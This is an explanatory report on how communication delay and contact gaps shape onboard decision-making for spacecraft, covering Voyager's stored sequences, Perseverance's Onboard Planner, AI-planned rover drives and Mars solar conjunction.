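# Space missions where communication delay and contact gaps require decisions on board

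## Light delay, contact gaps and who decides aboard a spacecraft

Onboard authority is the set of decisions that a spacecraft, or the crew inside it, may make and carry out without approval from Earth. On most missions that set is small. Engineers on the ground read the spacecraft's data, decide what it should do and transmit the commands. This works well close to Earth but gets harder with distance, because radio signals travel at the speed of light. When a probe at Saturn reports a fault, instructions from Earth cannot reach it for more than two hours. Some events are over by then, so only the spacecraft or its crew can respond in time.

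### How long a reply takes

A signal that covers a distance d at the speed of light c arrives after a time d/c. This one-way time is the light-time delay. A report and the reply to it take twice as long:

round-trip time = 2d/c

Astronomers measure distances between planets in astronomical units. One unit is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, which light crosses in about 499 seconds. A signal's round-trip time in seconds is therefore about 998 times the distance in astronomical units. When Mars is one unit from Earth, the round trip takes just under 17 minutes.

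The delay to each planet varies because the planets move. The Canadian Space Agency's *Planet Mars in numbers* lists the distance to Mars as 55.7 to 401 million kilometres, a factor of about seven. The table applies the formula to Mars and four other destinations, using rounded distances.

| Destination | Distance from Earth (million km) | Light-time delay, one way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
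| Moon | 0.36–0.41 | 1.2–1.4 s | 2.4–2.7 s |
| Venus | 38–261 | 2.1–14.5 min | 4.2–29 min |
| Mars | 55.7–401 | 3.1–22.3 min | 6.2–44.6 min |
| Jupiter | 588–968 | 33–54 min | 1 h 5 min – 1 h 48 min |
| Saturn | 1,195–1,660 | 66–92 min | 2 h 13 min – 3 h 5 min |

### Delay, gaps, data rate and lifetime

Delay is one of four limits on control from Earth. Discussions often treat them as a single problem, but they have different remedies.

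Nothing shortens the light delay. A contact gap is a period when no signal can pass because a body blocks the path, no antenna is available or the Sun disturbs the link. A relay orbiter, which passes data between a surface vehicle and Earth, can close many of these gaps. A low data rate lengthens every exchange. A 10-megabit picture sent at 10 kilobits per second takes nearly 17 minutes to transmit, on top of the light delay. A bigger antenna helps but adds mass. A short working life is also a limit, because a lander on batteries has a fixed number of hours and does no science while it waits for an answer.

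A lunar rover may have to make its own decisions even though a signal takes under three seconds to reach the Moon and return. *Autonomy for Space Robots* (Nesnas, Fesq and Volpe, 2021) discusses Intrepid, a proposed rover that would drive 1,800 kilometres across the Moon in four years and place instruments hundreds of times along the way. It would have to work largely on its own because antenna time and data rate are too limited for constant supervision. According to *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020), people could intervene no more than once every 6 to 16 kilometres. At the rover's average pace, that means once every five to thirteen days. The same paper mentions a Mercury lander concept that would work through six weeks of night with no contact.

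### The response-time test

Distance alone does not settle whether a decision has to move on board. The event matters just as much. Engineers call the traditional arrangement ground in the loop: the spacecraft sends data, people on Earth decide, and the spacecraft waits for their command. It can work only if

time available to respond > wait for contact + time to send the data + round-trip time + time people need to decide

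The last term is often large and easy to forget. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team running the Mars rover Curiosity receives new data and plans the next one to three sols (Martian days of about 24 hours and 40 minutes). Twenty minutes of light time is minor compared with a planning cycle like that.

Amini and colleagues test whether a spacecraft must make decisions on board by comparing how long communication takes with how fast the spacecraft and its surroundings change. If communication is slower, a plan written in advance cannot guarantee safe control. Nesnas and colleagues are stricter. They require that the environment or the spacecraft be changing, that the change be unpredictable, and that the response be due before the next exchange with Earth. The second condition excludes many cases, such as an orbiter at Saturn.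 Radio signals take more than an hour to reach it, but its path follows well-understood physics, so engineers can write its commands weeks ahead.

A rover makes a convenient worked example. NASA JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel* gives a top speed of 120 metres per hour for Perseverance when it drives itself. (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which operates the rover.) During a 20-minute round trip it covers

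120 m/h × 20/60 h = 40 m

Suppose a picture shows a dangerous rock 30 metres ahead. Even if a driver on Earth reacts instantly, the command to stop arrives five minutes after the rover has reached the rock. If people take half an hour to study the picture first, the rover will have gone 100 metres by the time the command arrives.

The rover could instead drive 10 metres, stop, and wait for approval. If people on Earth decided instantly, it would cover 10 metres every 25 minutes, or 24 metres per hour, a fifth of its top speed. If each decision took half an hour, it would cover about 11 metres per hour. In ordinary driving, the delay therefore slows the rover but does not endanger it, because a parked rover stays where it is. But some situations leave no time to consult anyone, and Nesnas and colleagues give the example of a rover starting to slide down a steep slope. A vehicle in flight always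 has this problem because it cannot park and wait.

### Command sequences, fault protection and safe mode

For decades, spacecraft made very few decisions on board. They mostly followed command sequences, which are lists of timed or ordered commands that engineers write and check on Earth and the spacecraft execute as written. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* (Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, about 2005) gives the example of a sequence for turning a spacecraft, which switches on thruster A at a stated day, hour, minute and tenth of a second, then switches it off 2.3 seconds later. The sequence does not check whether the spacecraft already points the right way.

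The alternative is to send a goal, such as holding a certain orientation while the camera photographs a target, and let software calculate the thruster firings. An onboard planner extends this to whole days of work, choosing and reordering activities based on the vehicle's measured state and goals set by the ground. Frost (2011), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space*, distinguishes such autonomy from automation. An automated system follows a script and stops for human help when it meets something the script does not cover, while an autonomous one makes its own choices.

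When equipment fails, onboard software called fault protection detects the failure and responds, usually by putting the spacecraft into safe mode. In this minimal state, the spacecraft stops its work, keeps its power and temperature within limits, and waits for instructions from Earth. NASA's engineering guideline *Fault Protection* describes how the software ends the stored command sequence, switches off non-essential equipment and preserves two-way radio contact. The agency's software handbook defines a safe state as one in which the spacecraft should need no immediate commands to stay healthy.

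Safe mode gives people time to think, but it interrupts the mission. Dawn, a probe that travelled to the dwarf planet Ceres on a low-thrust electric engine, lost four days of thrust after one safe mode event. Amini and colleagues report that this delayed its first planned orbit there by 26 days. During a landing or a fast flyby, a pause could make the whole mission fail, so engineers often disable or restrict fault protection in critical phases.

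### What a mission can delegate

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, defines an autonomous system as one that pursues goals "within delegated and bounded authority", in AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025). The wording is useful because it treats authority as something that people hand over in portions. At least five kinds of decision can move on board separately:

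- **Stopping.** Software may halt an activity and put the spacecraft into safe mode. Nearly every spacecraft has this authority, and it is usually the least risky to grant, since people then decide what happens next.
- **Steering.** Software may choose the path to a place that people have picked. The ground can still fence it in, as rover drivers do when they mark safe and unsafe zones on a map.
- **Scheduling.** Software may reorder, delay or drop activities as time and power allow.
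- **Choosing targets.** Software may decide what to observe. On Curiosity a program called AEGIS aims a laser instrument at rocks. According to Amini and colleagues, it hit the preferred kind of outcrop over 93% of the time, against 24% for blind aiming.
- **Risking the vehicle.** Software may commit to an act that nobody can undo, such as a descent to an unmapped surface.

Many industries grade autonomy on a single scale of five or six levels, and *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) applies this approach to spacecraft. A single number can hide how a spacecraft's autonomy varies by task and by mission phase. A rover may steer itself all afternoon while people on Earth choose every destination, and a lander may take an irreversible risk during descent and then sit still until it receives a command.

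### Two accounts of why authority grows

People who work on spacecraft autonomy explain its growth in two ways. The first is that authority moves on board when no alternative exists. Nesnas and colleagues write that autonomy "only gets adopted when it is absolutely necessary" to achieve the mission's objectives, as it is for landing on Mars. They say that higher productivity rarely outweighs a perceived increase in risk, and they would like that to change. Frost similarly writes that autonomous software gets aboard mainly by enabling or saving a mission.

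Newer work makes the same point about future missions. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) says that moving decisions to onboard software is the only way to overcome the limits of latency and bandwidth. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) notes that a delay or blackout can make the ground's response arrive too late, and proposes bounded authority on board. These claims about what missions will need are weaker evidence about why space agencies grant authority, since a mission may not get what it needs.

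Some engineers doubt that onboard decision-making is so necessary. According to Nesnas and colleagues, these sceptics argue that situations in deep space are too varied and risky to leave to a machine, that delays across the solar system are under ten hours, and that Cassini was very successful at Saturn with people in the loop. Nesnas and colleagues reply that this case holds only while people can predict the results of their commands and the spacecraft can wait for them. A lander on Jupiter's moon Europa may meet neither condition, because it would be short-lived and would work on a surface no spacecraft has touched.

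On the second account, software gains authority once tests and flights have built confidence in it. Freed and colleagues argue that mission managers refuse intelligent control software because they do not trust it, and that a long history of use may do more than anything else to build that trust. They propose handing over authority in small steps, letting software first adjust the timing of commands, then their order, then the method for reaching a goal, and finally the choice of goals.

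The evidence comes from a water-recycling system at NASA's Johnson Space Center, which control software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 test hours. At first the engineers insisted that someone stay overnight to watch, but after three months they let the system run alone at night. No delay or contact gap forced that decision, so it is a fairly clear example of people giving software more authority because they had gained confidence in it. But the system was on the ground, where a person could walk in and turn a valve.

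Castano and colleagues likewise name user trust as one of the biggest barriers to adoption, and want tools that show operators why the software did what it did. *LLMSat* (2024), which proposes a spacecraft agent built on a large language model, adds that better software will not be enough and that operators should work with such a system long before launch. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) gives trust its own scale, separate from the one for technical readiness.

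The two accounts predict different histories. If necessity drives the process, onboard authority should cluster in the short periods when a reply from Earth would come too late. Software should get authority in those periods even if it has little track record, and people should take it back afterward. A good record should make little difference wherever waiting is possible. If confidence drives the process, authority should start with low-stakes tasks and spread to tasks that people could have handled from Earth. Later missions should reuse proven software, and an agency whose mission needs untried software should redesign the mission or shelve it.

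Early missions give some support to each account. In 1999 the Remote Agent, a planning and fault-diagnosis program, controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. The original plan gave it control of the whole spacecraft for the whole mission, but Freed and colleagues recount how managers cut this to partial control during a two-week non-critical period. It met its goals, but little followed. Amini and colleagues say such demonstrations do not carry over into routine science missions, and even flight-proven functions see little regular reuse. This counts against the second account, though its defenders can reply that a few days of flight are not a long history. Earth Observing-1, a satellite in Earth orbit, supports the second account. Its managers allowed planning software aboard only after the main mission was complete, and later adopted it for everyday operations even though no long communication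 delay required it.

Nesnas and colleagues note that missions often trim their objectives until conventional control is enough, so whether a mission needs onboard decisions depends partly on what its team has agreed to give up. Need and trust can also act together. Deep Impact was a probe built to hit a comet about 7 kilometres wide at 10 kilometres per second. Amini and colleagues write that onboard navigation was unavoidable for the final approach, and that engineers could model and supervise it well enough to trust it. Because both causes were present, Deep Impact cannot show which one mattered more. Better evidence comes from missions where the need was plain but the software had no record, and from missions where the software had a good record but people on Earth could easily have waited.

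## Voyager and the Mars rovers: commands prepared in advance

On most missions, engineers deal with delay by writing command sequences days or months before the spacecraft needs them. They send the sequences early, and the spacecraft runs them whether or not it is in contact with Earth. This works as long as the engineers can predict what will happen. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, operates well on stored commands. The Mars rovers are roughly a hundred times closer, but they lose part of almost every working day because they rely on stored commands.

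### How engineers build a sequence

A sequence starts as a list of requests. Scientists ask for observations, engineers add maintenance and radio contacts, and planners fit everything into the available time and power. Each item then becomes a series of timed commands. Before transmitting them, the team runs the commands through a simulator and checks them against flight rules, which forbid combinations that could damage the spacecraft. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mission Systems Engineering*, report about 800 such rules for the Mars rover Perseverance. When the rover landed in 2021, software could check about 60 of them, and people checked most of the others by hand. The spacecraft stores the finished sequence and carries out each command when its clock reaches the right time or the previous command ends.

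Timed commands depend on estimates of how long each activity takes. If a set of pictures needs anything from 10 to 20 minutes, a cautious planner starts the next activity at minute 20. On a rover, an activity that overruns may force the cancellation of the next one and of everything that depends on it, and people then have to work out where the plan failed before they can write another. Mars planners therefore choose durations long enough that this happens in fewer than one plan in 100. As a result, the rover finishes early and sits idle on most other days.

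### Voyager 1 at one light-day

NASA launched Voyager 1 in 1977 to fly past Jupiter and Saturn. In November 2026 it reached a distance of about one light-day, or 25.9 billion kilometres. If it reports a problem, no answer can reach it for two days.

Each Voyager spacecraft's computers have about 70 kilobytes of memory in total and do no planning. A baseline sequence of commands stored on board repeats the routine measurements and transmissions. The team on Earth sends shorter sequences for anything extra, such as calibrating an instrument. Simple control software uses a Sun sensor and a star tracker to keep the antenna pointing at Earth.

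Fault protection handles problems that the sequences do not cover. For example, an onboard timer restarts whenever a command arrives. If it runs out, the software switches to the spare receiver in case the one in use has failed. In October 2024 engineers commanded Voyager 1 to turn on a heater, which should have been harmless. Fault protection responded by cutting the data rate, then turned off the main transmitter and switched to a weaker one that the spacecraft had not used since 1981. By 22 October, six days after the command, the team had found the new signal and confirmed that the link worked. The software had made the switch without approval from Earth, using a short list of responses that engineers had written decades earlier.

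In July 2023 a faulty set of commands turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth, and contact stopped. The spacecraft could not identify the mistake, but its stored instructions included several routine resets of its orientation each year, with the next due in October. The team restored contact in August with a very powerful transmission from Australia. Without it, the October reset would probably have done the same.

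Voyager 1 needs very little onboard authority despite a two-day round trip for signals, because it does not meet the other conditions that Nesnas and colleagues set for moving a decision on board. It crosses almost empty space, and engineers can calculate its path years ahead. They can also plan for the decline in its power supply, which falls by about four watts a year. Most of what its instruments measure changes slowly, so a late reply from Earth rarely does much harm. When a memory chip failed in November 2023, the spacecraft sent unusable data for five months while engineers found the cause and moved the affected code elsewhere. The mission lost measurements, but the wait never put it in much danger.

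A spacecraft can handle a fast event with a stored sequence of commands if people can predict the event. When Voyager 2 flew past Neptune in August 1989, a signal took just over four hours to reach Earth, so no one on the ground could have reacted to the closest approach before it was over. Navigators had measured the spacecraft's path well enough to write the camera commands beforehand, and they sent late corrections as their estimates improved. Because Voyager 2 had only one working receiver, engineers also stored a reduced version of the encounter sequence on board that could run if no further commands arrived.

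### One planning cycle on Mars

A rover has much less predictable surroundings. Its wheels slip, its drill meets rock of unknown hardness and its motors need more heating on a cold morning. Rabideau and Benowitz (2017), in *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover*, blame the difficulty of rover operations on the combination of this uncertainty with scarce communication, which forces the ground to send instructions for one or more sols at a time. (Mars 2020 is the mission that carries Perseverance.)

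A typical cycle starts in the Martian afternoon. The rover finishes a drive, photographs its new surroundings and sends the pictures to a relay orbiter. The rover's timetable depends largely on when orbiters pass overhead. On Earth, engineers check the rover's health and position. Scientists pick targets from the new pictures, drivers plot the next route, and planners combine the requests into a plan that the battery can support. The team then simulates the commands, reviews them and transmits them in time for the next Martian morning. Before a weekend, the team may write commands for three Martian days at once.

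According to Hazelrig and colleagues, when Curiosity and the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed, their teams needed two eight-hour shifts per cycle. Curiosity's team had cut this to about seven hours by 2020. Perseverance's mission plan called for five hours from the first day, because the mission needed that pace to meet all its science goals.

Mars rovers waste more time. In a conventional plan, a master sequence starts each group of commands at a fixed time. The rover heats a motor for as long as a pessimistic forecast requires, then waits for the scheduled start even if the motor is already warm. It also waits after any activity that ends early, and waiting uses energy. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, notes that being awake drains the battery faster than the rover's generator can recharge it. The rover therefore sleeps for short periods during the day.

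Pessimistic forecasts also keep work out of the plan. On Curiosity's sol 1170, for example, the predicted battery charge was so low that planners dropped the disposal of a rock sample and shortened some weather measurements (Gaines, 2025, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*). If the battery turns out fuller than forecast, it is too late to restore the cut work.

Separate safety margins make the loss larger than it needs to be. Suppose a plan has *n* activities whose overruns are independent, and the duration of each varies with a standard deviation of σ. If planners protect each activity with a margin of 2σ, the total is

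separate margins = 2nσ

Independent overruns partly cancel out, so a single reserve shared by all of them can be smaller for the same level of protection:

shared margin = 2σ√n

For four activities whose durations each have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, that is 40 minutes instead of 80. A fixed timetable gains little from this reduction because each start time needs its own margin. Software on the rover can use it because it detects when each activity ends.

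### What the Onboard Planner decides

Perseverance carries such software, called the Onboard Planner. Ground controllers send it a plan file instead of a master sequence. For each activity, the file lists the predicted duration and energy use, when it may run, which other activities must come first, and whether it is mandatory or optional.

Energy use is difficult to predict even with the rover's own measurements. The energy needed for heating depends on the time of day, and two activities that use the same warm parts can share the heating. The planner therefore cannot assign an activity a fixed amount of energy before scheduling it. To keep the calculation manageable, it divides the day into intervals of, for example, 15 minutes and assumes a constant temperature within each.

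The planner takes activities in order of priority. For each one, it starts with the period the ground has allowed and rules out any start time that would break a limit, such as the minimum battery charge or the maximum power draw. It then puts the activity into a remaining slot and adds the necessary heating and waking. It never moves an activity it has already placed. This can produce a worse schedule, or leave out an activity that a more thorough search would have fitted in. But the rover's processor runs at only 133 megahertz and has about 90 software tasks to handle. Gaines reports that the planner takes six seconds on average to build a schedule.

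A second program checks the schedule about once a second. It can start an activity early if the rover is idle and everything is ready, or delay it if the previous one is still running. If the delay grows too long, the program drops the activity. The planner makes a new schedule after larger unexpected changes, when the rover wakes, and at regular intervals while it is awake. In *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, Reich and Chien (2025) report an average of about 16 schedules per sol, ranging from 5 to 55.

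The division of authority looks like this:

| Decision | Master sequence | Onboard Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Which activities to request | Ground | Ground |
| Commands within an activity | Ground | Ground |
| Start times | Ground, with margin | Rover, within limits set by the ground |
| Heating, waking and sleeping | Ground | Rover |
| Whether to run an optional activity | Not available | Rover, if time and energy allow |
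| Communication windows | Ground | Ground |
| Fault limits | Ground | Ground |

The planner starts and stops sequences that people have written, and doesn't directly control motors or instruments. Its sleep requests go through the same checks as requests from Earth, and the same fault monitors guard against both human and planner mistakes. If an observation has to happen at a particular time, scientists can prevent the planner from moving it.

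These limits also made the planner easier to check. Hazelrig and colleagues first expected to simulate many possible days for every plan. But the instruments share parts and most cameras work only in daylight, which limits how a day can vary, so they simulated only the most likely day. The team also never lets the rover choose between activities such as driving and drilling.

### From proposal to daily use

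JPL engineers had long wanted an onboard scheduler on Mars. Hazelrig and colleagues recount that in 2007 they proposed one for Spirit and Opportunity together with AEGIS, the program that picks targets for instruments. The mission approved AEGIS but turned down the scheduler. Engineers considered a scheduler again while designing Curiosity but left it out.

Development of Perseverance's planner began in 2016, partly funded by work towards a Europa lander, whose own proposed planner builds on similar ideas. The original aim was to start using it 90 days after landing. However, *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) shows a pause in the wider project from April 2020 to May 2022. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, much basic ground software was still missing shortly before the landing. Four months beforehand, just packaging a set of commands took more than two hours.

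Perseverance therefore landed in February 2021 under conventional control, but its operators were already using an automatic scheduler on the ground. By March 2021, the scheduler was arranging the rover's sleep and heating for daily operations, and another tool explained the schedule to users (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021). Operators could get used to planning with constraints while still sending fixed commands.

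The test campaign for the flight software began in October 2021. Reich and Chien count 182 test cases and 59 problem reports. The delay let engineers test the planner on plans that the rover had already carried out over about 500 sols, and this real data replaced a planned set of randomised simulations. Three small trials on Mars followed between May and July 2023, and more than 150 staff received training.

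The planner took control on 5 October 2023. The team had written down the conditions under which it would go back to master sequences, for example if planning shifts stayed too long. It was especially nervous about heating, and promised to revert "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly". A week later, the rover collected its first rock sample under the planner, a task that some people had said would always be too complex and risky for it.

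In the planner's first year of use, Gaines counts five anomalies caused by flaws in the flight software. Two caused the rover to lose an activity, but none led the team to abandon the planner. Operators have returned to master sequences only for special situations, such as software updates, safe mode and the weeks when the Sun disrupts radio contact. Chien's *Trusted AI on Mars* (2026) reports that the planner had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 sols by December 2025.

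### How much the planner gained

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports on a paper that puts the increase in science productivity at more than 10%. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, write that idle time has fallen significantly. Earlier figures give some idea of where the gain comes from:

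- **Optional work.** In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of optional activities ran successfully. They added about 7.7% to the work that the team had directly ordered.
- **Driving.** Moffi and colleagues credit the planner with nearly 800 extra metres in its first year or so, and as much as 75 metres in one drive. Perseverance drove about 13 kilometres under the planner up to January 2025, so this is an increase of roughly 6%.
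- **Recovery from failure.** On sols 942 and 947 the rover failed to collect a sample. Both times the planner shut the rover down early instead of leaving it awake for the rest of the scheduled activity. This saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40% of the battery's charge, and allowed another attempt on the next sol without a day of recharging.

Some observations also improved. SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic compounds, works best in a certain temperature range, and conservative heating often warmed it past that range. To avoid this, the planner can start heating later or begin the measurement sooner.

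The benefit looks real but modest. Nearly all of these numbers come from people who built or operate the planner, and there is no second Perseverance for comparison. The numbers also measure different things, so they can't be added together. Before the landing, analysts expected the planner to shorten the main mission by about 70 sols, or 7% of its planned one and a half Martian years (about 1,000 sols). The later results are close enough to this forecast to be believable.

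The rover's total distance is weaker evidence of the planner's effect, because the planner can give a drive more time but separate navigation software does the steering. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that Perseverance passed the Opportunity rover's record on 11 October 2026, after driving more than 45 kilometres. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) attributes Perseverance's speed relative to Curiosity partly to better computing for self-driving and partly to a strategy of long drives between sampling sites.

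### Routes from a generative model

Human drivers normally plan Perseverance's routes by studying the terrain and marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For two drives in December 2025, JPL engineers gave this job to Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how the model examined orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

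Engineers first ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. According to JPL's announcement, the model created the route without human route planners. The trade publication Payload adds that engineers made small changes to the plan, based on images the model did not have.

The two drives changed who plans the route on Earth but gave the rover no new authority. The model ran on the ground, and the rover received waypoints as usual. Perseverance could already choose its own path around obstacles between waypoints. Maimone and colleagues' table of driving modes shows that it had covered 75% of its distance this way by 11 December 2025, while staying out of zones that people had marked as forbidden. (Their text gives over 90% for autonomous driving without explaining the difference.) Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover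 Drive* cites the engineers' estimate that the method will halve the time needed to plan a route, though two drives are too few to confirm this.

A less publicised test on 2 February 2026 did move a decision to Mars. According to Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days*, a rover's estimate of its position becomes less certain the farther it drives. Until then, people had to locate the rover on a map and send a correction, which took a full communication cycle. In the test, Perseverance updated its position itself by comparing its own pictures with a stored map from orbit. The processor it used has faulty memory, so the software accepts a position only when two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. Maimone and colleagues expect the method to allow drives of a kilometre or more from a single plan.

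### Why the mission adopted the planner

An onboard scheduler is useful because the communication delay prevents operators on Earth from reacting when an activity ends 20 minutes early. But the delay alone cannot explain the decision to give Perseverance one. Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity worked under the same delay, and their teams rejected schedulers. Perseverance itself operated without one for more than two and a half years and collected samples during that time.

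The stated reason for the onboard planner was productivity. *Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover*, written before the landing, justifies the software by the work a rover could do with time and energy it would otherwise waste. Moffi and colleagues write more strongly that Perseverance "HAD to be more productive" per sol than Curiosity, because it had to collect and store samples as well as study rocks. This is a much weaker kind of necessity than a landing imposes. Conventional operation might not have met the mission's goals in time, but the rover would have been just as safe without the planner. The planner is therefore an exception to the claim by Nesnas and colleagues that higher productivity rarely outweighs a perceived increase in risk.

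The timing of the planner's takeover seems to have depended on demonstrations that it worked, though the mission probably wanted it for other reasons. Planning software had run the Earth Observing-1 satellite for years while Curiosity was being designed, but that record was not enough to get a scheduler aboard the rover. Cost or computing power may have mattered as much as distrust. For Perseverance, the developers could test the planner against old plans from the same rover, the operators already used a similar scheduler on the ground, and the mission could easily return to the old method. Hazelrig and colleagues admit that the planner had more unresolved risks than the old method when it took over. They now place the two in the same risk category.

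Because of this record, the team expanded the planner's use more than its authority. The planner quickly went from handling simple days to handling sampling, but people still choose the activities and write every command in them. Development of its flight software had ended by March 2025. Moffi and colleagues write that the team had already dropped a planned feature that would have let the planner consider the remaining data storage before running optional work, because the feature would have saved too little.

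## Contact gaps at Mars: solar conjunction and relay orbiters

About every 26 months the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and NASA stops sending commands to its spacecraft there for two weeks or more. This is the longest routine contact gap the rovers face. During those weeks, Perseverance's team reduces the rover's onboard decision-making by taking the Onboard Planner out of service and returning to fixed command sequences, while the rover parks and does routine work. For the shorter daily gaps, NASA uses relay orbiters to improve the link rather than giving the rovers much more authority to make decisions.

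### Why commanding stops

Earth circles the Sun in about 365 days and Mars in 687. The two line up on opposite sides of the Sun each time Earth gains a full lap:

1 / (1/365.25 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days

Astronomers call this alignment solar conjunction. Mars is then close to its greatest distance, so a signal also takes about 20 minutes to arrive.

Seen from Earth, Mars drifts past the Sun at roughly 0.28 degrees per day. The Sun's disc is about half a degree wide, so a planet passing squarely behind it disappears for about two days. Trouble starts well before that, because hot ionized gas streams outward from the Sun. Free electrons in the gas slightly change the speed of a radio wave, and the gas is uneven and always moving, so the signal's timing and strength flicker. A receiver may then mistake a 1 for a 0. If controllers stop commanding whenever Mars is within 2 degrees of the Sun, the pause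 lasts

4 degrees / 0.28 degrees per day ≈ 14 days

That matches the pause that NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* announced for 11 to 25 November 2023. The pause's length varies because the orbits are not perfect circles and engineers may choose a wider margin.

Transmission errors do more harm on the way to Mars than on the way to Earth, because a rover might carry out a damaged command, whereas people can ask for a damaged picture again. Space.com's *Mars Missions Stop in Their Tracks as Red Planet Drifts to the Far Side of Sun* reported that Roy Gladden, manager of NASA's Mars Relay Network, worried before the 2019 conjunction that spacecraft "could act on a corrupted command".

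A command message carries extra bits calculated from its contents, and the spacecraft rejects the message if the bits don't match the contents. But a 16-bit check still accepts about one in 65,536 randomly garbled messages, and a long sequence can arrive with parts missing. Commands can also be wrong when sent, and one bad set misdirected Voyager 2's antenna even though reception was good. Near conjunction, engineers would need at least 20 minutes to learn of such a mistake, and the correction would have to pass through the same gas around the Sun.

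During solar conjunction, sending no commands is much less risky than sending them, as long as the vehicle can keep itself safe. NASA therefore stops transmitting commands but keeps listening. Pasadena Now reported that in 2023 the agency expected to receive health reports throughout the pause, except for the two days when Mars was fully behind the Sun.

### The conjunction of January 2026

The most recent conjunction peaked around 9 January 2026. The Indian Panorama's *Mars is back from blackout* (2026) dates the loss of contact from late December to mid-January, while Behind the Black's *Communications resume with Mars* (2026) gives its length as about three weeks. The first pictures received afterwards included one that Curiosity took on 20 January and one that Perseverance had taken on 15 January and stored until the link returned.

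The spacecraft had less independence than The Indian Panorama suggests when it writes that the blackout forced them into "autonomous mode". Before an earlier conjunction, in 2017, the chief engineer of NASA's Mars programme described the vehicles as "carrying out commands sent in advance" (NASA JPL, *For Moratorium on Sending Commands to Mars, Blame the Sun*).

Preparation takes weeks or months. In 2017 the rover teams looked for parking places where Curiosity and Opportunity would have something useful to study without moving. Engineers then write a plan that covers the whole pause, instead of the usual one to three sols, and leave room in memory for data that cannot be sent to Earth yet. They also have to allow for fault protection, for example by making sure that a no-command timer like Voyager's runs longer than the pause.

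The plan leaves out any activity that could put a vehicle in an unfamiliar situation. In 2023 Perseverance and Curiosity stayed parked and monitored the weather, radiation and changes on the surface. The small helicopter Ingenuity stayed on the ground and photographed moving sand. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and Mars Odyssey continued to take pictures, and a third NASA orbiter, MAVEN, studied how the atmosphere interacts with the Sun. In earlier conjunctions the InSight lander kept its robotic arm still while its seismometer monitored for marsquakes. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Lies Low With Sun Between Earth and Red Planet*, the orbiters relayed a little of the surface data during the 2021 pause, and the spacecraft stored most of the rest.

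By January 2026, InSight and Ingenuity had ended their missions and NASA had lost contact with MAVEN. The two rovers followed the same pattern as before, and NASA reported afterwards that both were sending back data collected during the gap.

This arrangement works because a parked rover meets the response-time test almost indefinitely. Nothing around it requires a response within three weeks, and if a fault occurs, safe mode can hold the rover until commanding resumes. Conjunction also takes up only two to three weeks in every 780 days, or about 2% to 3% of a long mission, and the instruments still work for much of that time. Software that could drive and drill unsupervised throughout conjunction would recover only part of the loss, and it would expose the rover to risk when nobody could help.

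### Why a rover sends its data through an orbiter

Contact gaps also occur every day because Mars turns, leaving a rover out of sight of Earth for about 12 hours. Even when Earth is in view, the direct link is slow.

The power that an antenna collects falls with the square of its distance from the transmitter. An orbiter 1,000 kilometres from a rover is 200,000 times closer than Earth is at 200 million kilometres, so each square metre of its antenna receives 40 billion times as much power as one on Earth. Dishes on Earth up to 70 metres wide make up for much, but not all, of that difference. The orbiter then sends the rover's data on to Earth. Orbiters have bigger radios, more solar power and more regular contact with Earth than a rover does, according to Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026).

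Jspace News gives a top speed of 2 megabits per second for the link from rover to orbiter. The example below assumes an average of 1 megabit per second, because the signal is weaker when the orbiter is near the horizon. Curiosity's direct link to Earth ranges from about 500 bits to 32 kilobits per second, depending on the distance and the receiving dish. The example assumes 5 kilobits per second for this link.

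| | Direct to Earth | Through an orbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Average data rate | 5 kilobits per second | 1 megabit per second |
| Transmission time per sol | 3 hours | Two passes of 10 minutes |
| Data per sol | 54 megabits | 1,200 megabits |
| Pictures of 10 megabits each | 5 | 120 |

The relay carries 22 times as much data as direct transmission does, in a ninth of the time, and also saves the rover's battery power. Even at 32 kilobits per second, three hours of direct transmission would deliver less than a third as much data as the relay.

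Relaying data through orbiters ties a rover to a fixed timetable. An orbiter at low altitude is above the rover's horizon for only minutes at a time, and on most orbits it does not pass over the rover at all. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter passes over at about 3 p.m. and 3 a.m. local time. A rover that finishes its drive before the afternoon pass can send pictures of its new surroundings in time for the team to plan the next sol. If it finishes later, the pictures have to wait for another orbiter, and the team may have to plan without them. The team then usually avoids driving or using the arm, because it does not know exactly what is in front of the rover. Each additional orbiter therefore adds capacity and gives the team more choice about when the rover's working day can end.

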